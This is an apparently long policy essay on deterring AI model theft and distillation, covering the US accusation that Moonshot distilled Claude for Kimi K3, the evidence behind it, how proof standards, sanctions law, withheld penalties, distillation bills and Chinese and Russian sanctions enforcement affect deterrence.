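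On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

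### Doubts about the accusation

Moonshot's defenders point to the short time between Fable's release and K3's launch. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company had trained a frontier model in just 15 days. *Moonshot K3 distillation controversy*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, puts the gap at about eighteen days and calls deep distillation in that time implausible.

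This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Moonshot built K3 mainly out of Fable's answers, since the main stage of training for a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes months. It is a weaker reply to the agencies, who alleged only that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data, which a developer can do in the last stage of training. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at about 10,000 transcripts, which a network of 20,000 accounts could collect in an afternoon. MindStudio notes that Fable had been public for a few days earlier, before export controls took it offline. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used several older Claude models.

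Other people noticed that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test on 17 July in which K3 did so in four out of ten conversations. With so few conversations, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. By 20 July the behaviour had stopped, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. The post describes the result as "not proof of a distillation", and its other findings are mixed. K3's scores on several personality measures were close to Claude's, but GLM 5.2's were almost as close. K3 used one of Claude's characteristic phrases in 11 per cent of its answers, compared with 88 per cent for Claude.

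Models quite often name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models did so under persistent questioning. Four of them named Anthropic, including one from the American non-profit AllenAI and one from the French company Mistral. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that named the wrong company mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. One explanation is that the internet contains a lot of text written by these companies' models, so a new model can learn the names even if its developer did not distill those models.

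The sign can also be missing when distillation has occurred. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses such slips to measure distillation, but Microsoft's Phi-4, which its developers openly trained on answers from GPT models, did not get the highest score.

The LessWrong post describes more specific evidence from tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. When Greenblatt wrote the beginning of K3's answers, K3 completed them with dated product names that Claude models do not use for themselves, such as one for a version of Claude Opus from November 2025. This makes it more likely that K3's training data contained records of requests to Claude. But the evidence points to an older model than Fable, and it does not show whether Moonshot collected the records itself or found them online.

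Bessent, whom Axios (2026) interviewed in October, has claimed that there are "watermarks". If he means a statistical watermark in Claude's output that reappeared in K3's, that would be far better evidence than K3 calling itself Claude, and Anthropic could let an independent laboratory repeat the test for it. But no such test appears to be public. People also use "watermark" loosely for any telltale habit, including a model's claim to be Claude.

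The agencies' advisory does not settle the matter either. Its section on attribution consists mostly of lists of models, and some entries are puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 had come out in January. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain some of the list, but no company outside Anthropic should have been able to distil Sonnet 4.5 in mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free. These oddities do not show that the main accusation is false, but they matter because the agencies are asking readers to trust unpublished evidence.

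Moonshot denies the charge. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said on 21 July that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture, as Li reported in *Kimi K3 Takes Off, and Moonshot Responds to the Controversy* (2026, in Chinese). Li adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, had conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. The concession is notable because OpenAI is one of the alleged victims, but a model can benefit from distillation even if most of its ability comes from elsewhere.

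The state-run Global Times gave Beijing's side in *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), which presented the American claims as groundless. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the paper that the claims reflected American anxiety about China's progress. Neither point addresses Anthropic's records of the accounts.

### What the public evidence reaches

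The evidence that large numbers of Claude's answers left Anthropic's servers through fake accounts is fairly strong. Showing that they did is the dispute's nearest equivalent to showing that weights left a laboratory. The evidence that K3 derives partly from those answers is suggestive. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges the model "somewhat distilled", which seems about right. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* supports sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved the distiller's model.

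The public mostly has to take the word of American companies and agencies on who the distillers are. Several of them have separately reached similar conclusions. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that OpenAI later told Congress that DeepSeek's employees had written code to get around its restrictions. The similar conclusions make a complete mistake unlikely, at least about DeepSeek, although the accusers all have an interest in the matter.

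The evidence about the Chinese government is the weakest. US intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Even if the agencies are right that the government knew of the companies' conduct, knowing of it is much less than ordering it, and would not make it an act of the Chinese state under the law of state responsibility.

### Why a stolen coin is easier to follow

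Investigators of cryptocurrency thefts have a large advantage, because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer in a public ledger. An exchange knows at once that its coins are gone, and anyone can see which address received them, how many arrived and where they went next. The ledger helped cryptocurrency companies freeze 43 per cent of the money from the October 2026 Binance theft, even though the thieves kept moving it to new wallets.

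The ledger does not identify the person behind an address, so investigators still need the other kinds of evidence to tie a theft to North Korea, such as malicious software or launderers they recognize. But a coin can be in only one wallet at a time, and the thief has to move it to spend it. A model's weights can be copied and used without being moved, so a thief can give one copy to an ally and run another for years without either appearing in a shared record.

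### How much proof is enough

The United States can impose sanctions on fairly thin evidence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department may add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. The Treasury's standard for freezing assets is similarly low. American courts generally defer to both departments, and judges may review secret evidence that the target never sees. Officials can therefore act on an intercepted message without revealing that they can intercept it.

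A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, based on evidence the defendant can challenge. American prosecutors can meet this standard when they can arrest the thief, as with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets. But most state hackers stay in their own countries. The Justice Department can still indict them, which requires only probable cause. An indictment lets it publish a detailed account of the theft, but no defence lawyer tests that account. Just Security doubts that prosecutors could easily treat a model's answers as trade secrets. Weights should be a much clearer case, because they are extremely valuable and developers keep them secret.

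It is harder to say what would convince an international body. The Security Council has no fixed standard of proof, and its members remember being misled in February 2003, when US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepted conversations and satellite pictures as proof that Iraq was hiding forbidden weapons. Much of the presentation turned out to be wrong. Under the MIRI draft, members may act on "credible evidence", but China would have a veto on the Executive Council. Chinese officials would probably not find an NSA assessment credible, and the NSA would be reluctant to show them how it reached that assessment.

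In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Kadi* case that European authorities must be able to provide evidence for at least one of their reasons for putting a person on a sanctions list. Governments that keep the evidence secret therefore risk losing in court.

Britain's response to the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, suggests a partial solution. Britain privately shared intelligence about Russia's role with its allies, and in late March more than twenty countries said they would expel Russian officials. In April the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed which nerve agent the attackers had used but did not identify them. Members of an AI agreement could let a neutral laboratory decide whether a model matches the stolen weights, and share intelligence about the culprit in confidence. The laboratory could do this only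 if members had obtained a copy of the model or a way to query it. Governments would also have to accept the most disputed findings, the thief's identity and its government's role, largely on trust.

### The cost of accusing the wrong state

A low standard of proof lets members punish more thefts, but they will also punish more states for thefts they did not commit. This weakens deterrence because a government that expects punishment either way has less reason not to steal. The earlier condition, V < q × L, assumed that a state which does not steal is safe. If members might punish it anyway with probability w, the condition becomes

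V < (q − w) × L.

Suppose a country would lose $10 billion from sanctions and values the model at $2 billion. If q is 21 per cent and there are no wrongful accusations, its expected loss from stealing is $2.1 billion, which is just enough to deter it. If there is a 2 per cent chance (w) that members will punish it for somebody else's theft, stealing adds only $1.9 billion to its expected loss, which is too little to deter it. The country with $40 billion at stake would still be deterred unless w reached 16 per cent.

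Members could therefore weaken deterrence by lowering their standard of proof. Suppose a laxer standard raised the chance of punishing a guilty state from 21 to 30 per cent, and the chance of punishing an innocent one from 1 to 12 per cent. Deterrence depends on the gap between these two chances, which would fall from 20 percentage points to 18.

The states most likely to be wrongly accused are those that people already tend to suspect. North Korea would be the first suspect, and a clever thief would encourage that suspicion. On the earlier assumptions, with China taking part, North Korea would be deterred only if it believed it had at least a 31 per cent chance of being punished for stealing. If it also expected a 10 per cent chance of being blamed for another state's theft, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would rise to about 41 per cent.

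Matching the penalty to the evidence could limit the damage. Members could respond to a plausible but unproven accusation with easily reversed steps, such as demanding inspections or temporarily halting some chip sales, and freeze central bank reserves only after a neutral laboratory and several intelligence services had examined the case. They would also need a procedure for clearing a state and lifting the penalties if new evidence pointed to another culprit. But careful examination takes time, and a stolen model may be most useful to the thief in the first few months.

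## Whether governments impose the penalties they threaten

Members that have traced a theft to a government may still decide not to punish that government. In the trading-country example, the chance that they act was 50 per cent. The best evidence on the real figure comes from the United States, which already has the legal powers it would need. It has used them against some foreign companies and decided not to use them against others.

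### American powers that already fit stolen weights

Executive Order 13694, which Obama signed in April 2015, lets the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners who steal trade secrets by hacking. It also covers anyone abroad who receives or uses such secrets knowing they were stolen. In each case the theft must pose a significant threat to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States.

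The clause on receiving stolen information would cover a company that buys stolen weights. It fits an intelligence service less well, because the clause requires a commercial advantage, private financial gain or use by a business. An amendment in January 2025 partly closed this gap by allowing sanctions just for breaking into the computers of Americans or their allies, if the threat is serious enough.

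The Treasury usually imposes these sanctions by adding the target to its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, according to its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The law firm Baker McKenzie says the freeze also covers any company in which blocked persons' combined stake is half or more.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since 5 January 2023, does not require hacking, so it could cover an employee who takes files out on a drive. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the president must determine that a foreign person knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, and that the theft poses the kind of threat the cyber order requires. The Act also covers people who gave the theft significant support, companies they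 control, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

Once the president has made that determination about a company, the Act requires at least five of twelve listed penalties. The twelve include an asset freeze, addition to the Entity List, a ban on large loans from American banks and exclusion from government contracts. For an individual, the penalties are an asset freeze and a visa ban.

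The Entity List is the most relevant of these powers for denial. It covers American goods and many foreign goods made with American technology. A committee of officials from several departments adds companies by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote. In October 2018 the Commerce Department listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory chip maker accused of receiving secrets stolen from the American company Micron. American equipment suppliers withdrew, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled within months. In February 2024 a federal judge acquitted the company of the related criminal charges.

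Jinhua's case shows that the Entity List can badly hurt a company that depends on American equipment, and that the government needs little proof to use it. Listing a company is also much faster than convicting it. Huawei had been on the list for seven and a half years when a jury convicted it, in November 2026, of conspiring to steal trade secrets and evade sanctions on Iran (Davis, 2026, *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*).

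### European and British cyber sanctions

The European Union has been able to freeze assets and ban travel over cyberattacks since May 2019. An attack must have a significant effect, which depends on factors including the nature of the stolen data and the attacker's economic gain. The EU may also act over an attack on another country, so a theft from a Californian laboratory could qualify. But every member government must agree to each addition to the sanctions list, and the rules do not clearly cover someone who only buys what a hacker has stolen.

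By the end of January 2025, the EU had listed 17 people and four organisations, about four names a year. They included two Chinese hackers and a Chinese company, listed in July 2020 over a campaign that took commercially sensitive data from multinational companies.

Britain has run its own sanctions regime since the end of 2020. A single minister can sanction a target on reasonable grounds for suspicion, so Britain can act faster than the EU. In March 2024 it joined the United States in sanctioning Wuhan Xiaoruizhi, a Chinese technology company, and two hackers linked to it. In December 2025 it sanctioned two more Chinese companies, i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group. The United States had sanctioned Integrity eleven months earlier.

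All these measures name companies, people or sometimes agencies, but not states. Under the EU's rules, a listing does not attribute the attack to a government. The US Treasury called Wuhan Xiaoruizhi a front for China's Ministry of State Security but sanctioned only the company and two men, according to NE Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure*. In December 2016 Obama sanctioned two Russian intelligence agencies over election interference, but spy agencies seldom keep much money in the US that could be frozen.

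To hurt a whole country, the United States would need something like its freeze on Russia's central bank reserves. A president can order that fairly quickly under the 1977 emergency powers law, the legal basis for most American sanctions. When presidents hold back, it is usually because of the political and economic consequences.

### Operation Zero

The United States first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act on 24 February 2026, more than three years after it became law. The case began when Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The contractor had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

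The Treasury identified the broker as Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company that openly advertises that it resells such tools to customers including the Russian government. The State Department sanctioned the company, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. According to King & Spalding, the department thought Zelenyuk had set up the affiliate partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The Treasury sanctioned the same three targets and four others under the cyber order on the same day.

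The Operation Zero case is a fairly close parallel to the sale of stolen weights. An insider copied software that is useful for hacking, and a middleman bought it to resell, probably to a government among others. The United States penalized the buyer as well as the thief, but it could not recover the tools and imposed no new penalty on the Russian state. Its response also carried little diplomatic risk, because relations with Russia were already poor and Operation Zero had little power to retaliate.

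### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

The second use of the Act concerned AI secrets and China. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), and included chip designs but not a finished model.

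While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors cited as evidence his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, in which he proposed to help China obtain world-class computing power.

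Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence insufficient and threw out the espionage counts against Ding on 20 August. It showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, though each count carries up to ten years. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

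On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two funds that MiraclePlus manages and a company that one of the funds owns. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the department sanctioned Zhisuan for knowingly taking part in the theft or benefiting from it, and MiraclePlus for supporting Zhisuan with seed money in return for a stake. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that this does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google.

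The Treasury's notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), sets out five measures against the related entities:

- a freeze on their property and a ban on transactions with them, except imports of goods
- a ban on American banks lending them more than $10 million in any 12 months
- a ban on foreign exchange transactions within American jurisdiction
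- a ban on bank transfers within American jurisdiction
- a ban on Americans buying significant amounts of their shares or debt

Operation Zero received the same five penalties. The freeze already forbids most of what the other four forbid, so a legal minimum of five penalties may be barely harsher than a minimum of one. The measures published for Operation Zero and the MiraclePlus entities do not include placement on the Entity List, although it is one of the available penalties and would do more than a loan ban to keep chips from an AI company. EconoTimes reports that Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities, but have no such period for Zhisuan.

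MiraclePlus is a more significant target than its part in the theft might suggest, because it grew out of the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, the American start-up programme, and has backed many young technology companies. Other Chinese investors may now look more carefully at founders who offer to rebuild a former employer's systems. The government also punished the companies without proving any link to the Chinese state, which it had failed to prove in court. But the penalties came 31 months after Ding's arrest. If penalties for stealing a model took that long, the model would probably have lost its lead over downloadable ones long before they were imposed.

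### Penalties held back

Governments have mostly not imposed the larger penalties they threaten. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone companies, to avoid endangering a trade truce with China. In June 2026 Reuters reported that U.S. officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List but held back the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

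A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over the distillation of American models. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies by name. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. As of early December, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned any of the six for distillation. The October sanctions concerned Google's designs, and the November chip rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything.

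Three months is not long, since sanctions on Moonshot would arrive in 2029 if the government takes as long as it did over MiraclePlus. Bessent's threat may still have some effect before then. The listings in the Reuters report are stronger evidence that political will is lacking, because officials had already agreed that the companies qualified. The officials may still have been right to wait if they got something valuable from Beijing in return.

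For deterrence, it matters a great deal which penalties a government holds back. Suppose the trading country expects that, if the members trace a theft to it, there is an 80 per cent chance of minor sanctions that cost it $50 million, and a 2 per cent chance of a full break that costs $40 billion. With the earlier 42 per cent chance that members detect and trace the theft, its expected loss is

0.42 × (0.8 × $0.05 billion + 0.02 × $40 billion) ≈ $0.35 billion,

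far less than the $2 billion the model is worth to it. Almost all of the expected loss comes from the full break, even though that is so unlikely. A government that always punishes front companies and almost never does more can therefore have an excellent enforcement record and deter very little.

### What China can do in return

China's ability to withhold rare earths helps explain Washington's caution. China refines about 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in the strong magnets inside cars, drones and missiles.

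On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced broad new export controls on rare earths and the technology for processing them. The same day it barred 14 foreign organisations, most of them American, from trade and investment in China. The South China Morning Post reported that one was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend the new rare earth controls and the Entity List extension for a year.

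In about a month, China got the United States to set aside a sanctions rule by threatening supplies that American factories could not quickly replace. The United States had made a similar retreat in 2018. That April, it banned exports to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE for breaking an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop its main operations. After Xi raised the ban with him, Trump had it replaced with a $1 billion fine and other conditions.

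China's ordinary sanctions are much milder. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) counts 39 additions to China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law list in 2025, down from 113 in 2024. Most targets are defence companies that have no civilian sales in China, or people and groups active on human rights. China suspended measures against five targets after the Busan meeting.

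In 2026, after Washington barred leading Chinese technology companies from defence contracts, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies. The ten included military drone makers and some companies involved in mining rare earths, according to Morning Star's *China hits back at US sanctions on its tech companies*. ABC News reported that when the United States sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, the Chinese commerce ministry called the act "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without specifying them. The ministry gave a similar warning before the November chip rule.

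Few countries other than China could retaliate on this scale. The withheld listings are therefore weak evidence of what the United States would do to a mid-sized trading country that stole a model, unless China chose to protect that country. They are much better evidence of how it would respond to a theft by a Chinese company or agency. An AI agreement that China helped to lead would face this difficulty from the start, because China would be the member most able to block punishment and also among the most capable of stealing a model.

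### Two bills on distillation

Some members of Congress want to leave the administration less choice. Two Republicans introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a stricter version in the U.S. Senate, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (S. 5252).

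Both bills would punish "model extraction attacks", in which someone gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks the owner's terms to extract a closed American model's abilities without permission, in order to build or improve another model. Officials could infer this purpose from signs such as the volume of requests, the coordinated use of many accounts, or activity that matches a rival model's development schedule. Both bills also cover resellers who knowingly provide accounts to banned users.

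| | House bill (H.R. 8283) | Senate bill (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Department that leads the assessment | State | Commerce |
| Deadline for the first assessment | 180 days after enactment | 180 days after enactment |
| Entity List | Officials must vote within 210 days on whether to add attackers, but only over attacks after the first assessment | Officials must add every identified attacker within 210 days |
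| Asset freeze | The president may impose it | The president must impose it, with no fixed deadline |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the president first certifies to Congress that it is in the national interest |

Under the House bill, a company that distilled Claude in 2026 would not face an Entity List vote for doing so. The president could also decline to freeze its assets, and would need no waiver to do so because the bill's penalties are optional. Under the Senate bill, by contrast, if the Commerce Department found that Moonshot had carried out an attack, Moonshot would go on the Entity List within about seven months of enactment unless the president publicly intervened.

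Neither bill clearly covers stolen weights. The House definition refers to "such querying", which copying a file does not involve. The Senate definition omits that phrase and covers any unauthorised extraction of a model's abilities, so it might include copying the weights. But the extraction must serve to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model, and a thief could argue that running the original does none of these. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence on acquiring, receiving or running stolen weights.

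Both bills also require officials to report which foreign government agencies have given attackers material help. If a state supported an attack, its companies would be punished, but neither bill sets a penalty for the agency's help.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Whether automatic penalties would deter more

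Supporters of mandatory sanctions want to stop officials from trading penalties away. If a law raised the chance that members act on a traced theft from 50 to 90 per cent in the trading-country example, the overall chance of sanctions would rise from 21 to about 38 per cent (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9). The loss needed to deter the theft of a $2 billion model would fall from $9.5 billion to $5.3 billion.

However, officials who want to avoid imposing the penalty can delay the finding that requires it. If their reluctance cut the chance that they trace the theft and acknowledge having done so from 70 to 40 per cent, the overall chance of a penalty would fall to 22 per cent, almost the same as under the discretionary law. If the chance of tracing and acknowledgement fell below about 39 per cent, the mandatory law would deter less than the discretionary one.

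American officials have avoided such findings before. A 1985 law barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear bomb. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so every year until 1989, despite growing evidence about Pakistan's programme, while they needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bush declined to certify in 1990, after the Soviet troops had left. Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act are also mandatory once the president makes the determination, but no president made one in the law's first three years.

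A 2017 law on Russian arms deals has the same design as that Act and requires at least five penalties from a list of twelve. The United States used the law against a Chinese military agency in 2018. Turkey, a NATO ally, received Russian air defence missiles in July 2019, but the United States did not sanction it under the law until December 2020. India began receiving the same missiles in 2021, and the United States has not sanctioned it under the law.

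The United States promptly imposed automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in May 1998, because nobody could deny the explosions and the law allowed no lasting waiver. The threat of these sanctions had not deterred either country from testing. Within months, Congress exempted farm exports, partly to help American wheat growers, and then let the president waive most of the remaining sanctions.

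But Miller presents evidence that the aid laws of the 1970s deterred states that depended on the United States. So legal commitments can probably help against such states, provided that officials cannot easily avoid making the finding that triggers the penalties. Officials can avoid that finding more easily for a stolen model than for a nuclear explosion, which seismometers on other continents detect.

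Mandatory penalties also carry diplomatic risks. The Senate bill's 210-day deadline could fall during trade talks or negotiations over an AI agreement. An agreement like the MIRI draft needs China as a founder, and China would be less willing to join if Washington had just frozen the assets of leading Chinese AI companies. China might also retaliate with rare earth controls, which would damage many industries outside AI. Neither bill specifies what a company must do to have the penalties lifted, so a listed company would have little reason to change its conduct.

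The Senate bill's waiver would reduce these harms, but it would also give Beijing a reason to press for waivers. The waiver would still improve on current practice, because a president who withheld a listing would have to tell Congress why in an unclassified report. The public knows about the 100 withheld listings only because a source told Reuters.

A law limited to the theft of frontier weights might deter more at lower cost. Such thefts should be much rarer than distillation, so a government could more easily commit to punishing every proven case. The fixed penalty could also be milder than the harshest one available. If members could bind themselves to impose a $10 billion penalty after nine in ten traced thefts, the trading country's expected loss would be 0.42 × 0.9 × $10 billion, or about $3.8 billion. That is nearly twice what the model is worth to that country, and more than ten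 times its expected loss from certain but minor sanctions combined with a full break that hardly anyone expects.

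## Whether China, Russia and private intermediaries would enforce the sanctions

Even if the United States and its allies always carried out their threats, they could do little to North Korea or Iran, because they have almost no lawful trade with either left to cut. Most further pressure has to come from the countries that still trade with these states and move their money, above all China and, to a lesser extent, Russia.

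### What China and Russia could withhold

China's trade with North Korea was $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026), which cites Chinese customs data. At that pace it will pass the 2025 total of $2.74 billion and the pre-pandemic high of $2.79 billion. A bridge between the two countries opened in October after sitting unused for 12 years, and by late November dozens of heavy trucks were gathering at the Chinese end. Joung Eun-lee, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, puts China's share of North Korea's trade at 96 to 98 per cent.

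That share somewhat overstates North Korea's dependence on China, because customs figures leave out weapons, smuggled goods, stolen cryptocurrency and the wages of workers abroad. South Korea's trade agency ranked Vietnam second and Tanzania third among the North's trading partners in 2025, according to Nasz Dziennik's *W 2025 r. handel zagraniczny Korei Płn. wzrósł o 16 proc* (2026, in Polish). Russia would surely rank above both if the agency counted weapons. The Korea Times reported that South Korea's intelligence service believes the North sent Russia large quantities of artillery shells and hundreds of short-range missiles between September 2023 and April 2026, in return for drone and missile technology. The service also estimates that North Korea's imports of refined oil from China and Russia in 2025 were more than seven times the UN limit.

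Iran depends on China mainly to buy its oil. *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* (Gornall, 2026) reports that China has taken roughly 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports for several years, and took about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025. At an assumed $60 a barrel, the 2025 purchases were worth about $31 billion. Iran's total trade with Russia was worth about $4.8 billion in 2024.

The oil trade has since collapsed, but sanctions were not the main cause. The US Navy reimposed a blockade of Iran's ports on 13 July 2026 (Liu and Chen, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, 2026). By September the flow to China had fallen to about a third of its 2025 level, and by early November Iran was exporting almost no oil (Bloomberg, *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says*, 2026). Some cargoes still get out by land and sea (The Wall Street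 Journal, *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*, 2026).

The economist Robin Brooks thinks little Iranian oil is getting past the US blockade. In *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (2026), he points out that China now imports about two million barrels a day less than before the war, which he says is what Iran used to export. This is suggestive, but the war has disrupted other Gulf exporters too, so some of the missing oil may be theirs. Either way, the naval blockade cut Iran's oil exports more within months than American sanctions on the oil trade had in years.

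### How the UN's enforcement weakened

A UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea from 2009 and reported to the Security Council. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024, when 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for it and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions themselves. The panel, which had been looking into Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons, closed at the end of April.

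In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, said that in 2024 North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery shells and rockets, and Russia had delivered more than a million barrels of refined oil between March and October. The team can publish findings that Russian or Chinese experts on a UN panel might have blocked. But it has no UN mandate, and Beijing and Moscow can dismiss it as a group of rival states.

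Enforcement against Iran has followed a similar course. On 26 September 2025 China and Russia asked the Security Council to delay the return of UN sanctions by six months, but only four members voted in favour and the sanctions returned on schedule. In October China and Russia joined Iran in telling the UN that the resolution behind the sanctions had expired. The snapback procedure prevented China and Russia from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make them inspect ships or close bank accounts. Russia has also signed treaties with North Korea in June 2024 and Iran in January 2025 in which the partners promise to oppose unilateral sanctions.

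China has shown that it can enforce sanctions when it wants to. North Korea's recorded exports fell 86 per cent in 2018, largely because China, which had been buying most of them, enforced the sanctions. It has since enforced them much less strictly. Sokolin and Hou (2026), in *North Korean trade with China rises 3.7% in August*, found that China's official trade statistics now include goods that UN resolutions probably ban. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Pyongyang in June 2026, and Kim Jong Un was visiting Beijing in early December.

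### Why other countries trade with a target

Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) examines about sixty years of American sanctions and attributes much of their failure to countries that step in to help the target. Some do so for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did when it subsidised Cuba. Others do so because their companies can make money. A state under sanctions has few suppliers and few customers, so it buys above the market price and sells below it.

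Early also found that close allies of the United States are often among the worst offenders. Companies in the United Arab Emirates traded heavily with Iran while their government relied on American protection. Firms in such places have good access to both sides, and their governments can expect Washington to be reluctant to punish an ally. AI chips have likewise reached Chinese companies through Malaysia and other countries on good terms with the United States. A state that has stolen a model may therefore find it easier to get chips through a trading hub friendly to the United States than through Russia.

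Traders who are only after profit will also leave when the trade stops being profitable. China's small independent refineries bought Iranian oil because it was cheap. When the blockade made it scarce, Gornall reports, they arranged to buy up to 20 million barrels of other crude, much of it Iraqi, for October and November. That is about 330,000 barrels a day, less than a quarter of what China bought from Iran in 2025. But the refineries acted in their own interests and did not need Beijing to change its policy.

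### How the United States puts pressure on a foreign bank

Secondary sanctions rely on the same motive. Suppose a Chinese bank has a customer who imports soybeans from Brazil and has to pay in dollars. The bank keeps a dollar account, called a correspondent account, at a large bank in New York. When the customer pays, the New York bank takes the money from that account and sends it to the seller's bank.

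The United States usually has no authority to order a Chinese bank to drop a North Korean client, but it can forbid a New York bank to keep the Chinese bank's dollar account open. The Chinese bank would then struggle to make dollar payments for any of its customers, including those who have never dealt with North Korea. Other foreign banks would probably avoid it for fear of losing their own dollar accounts.

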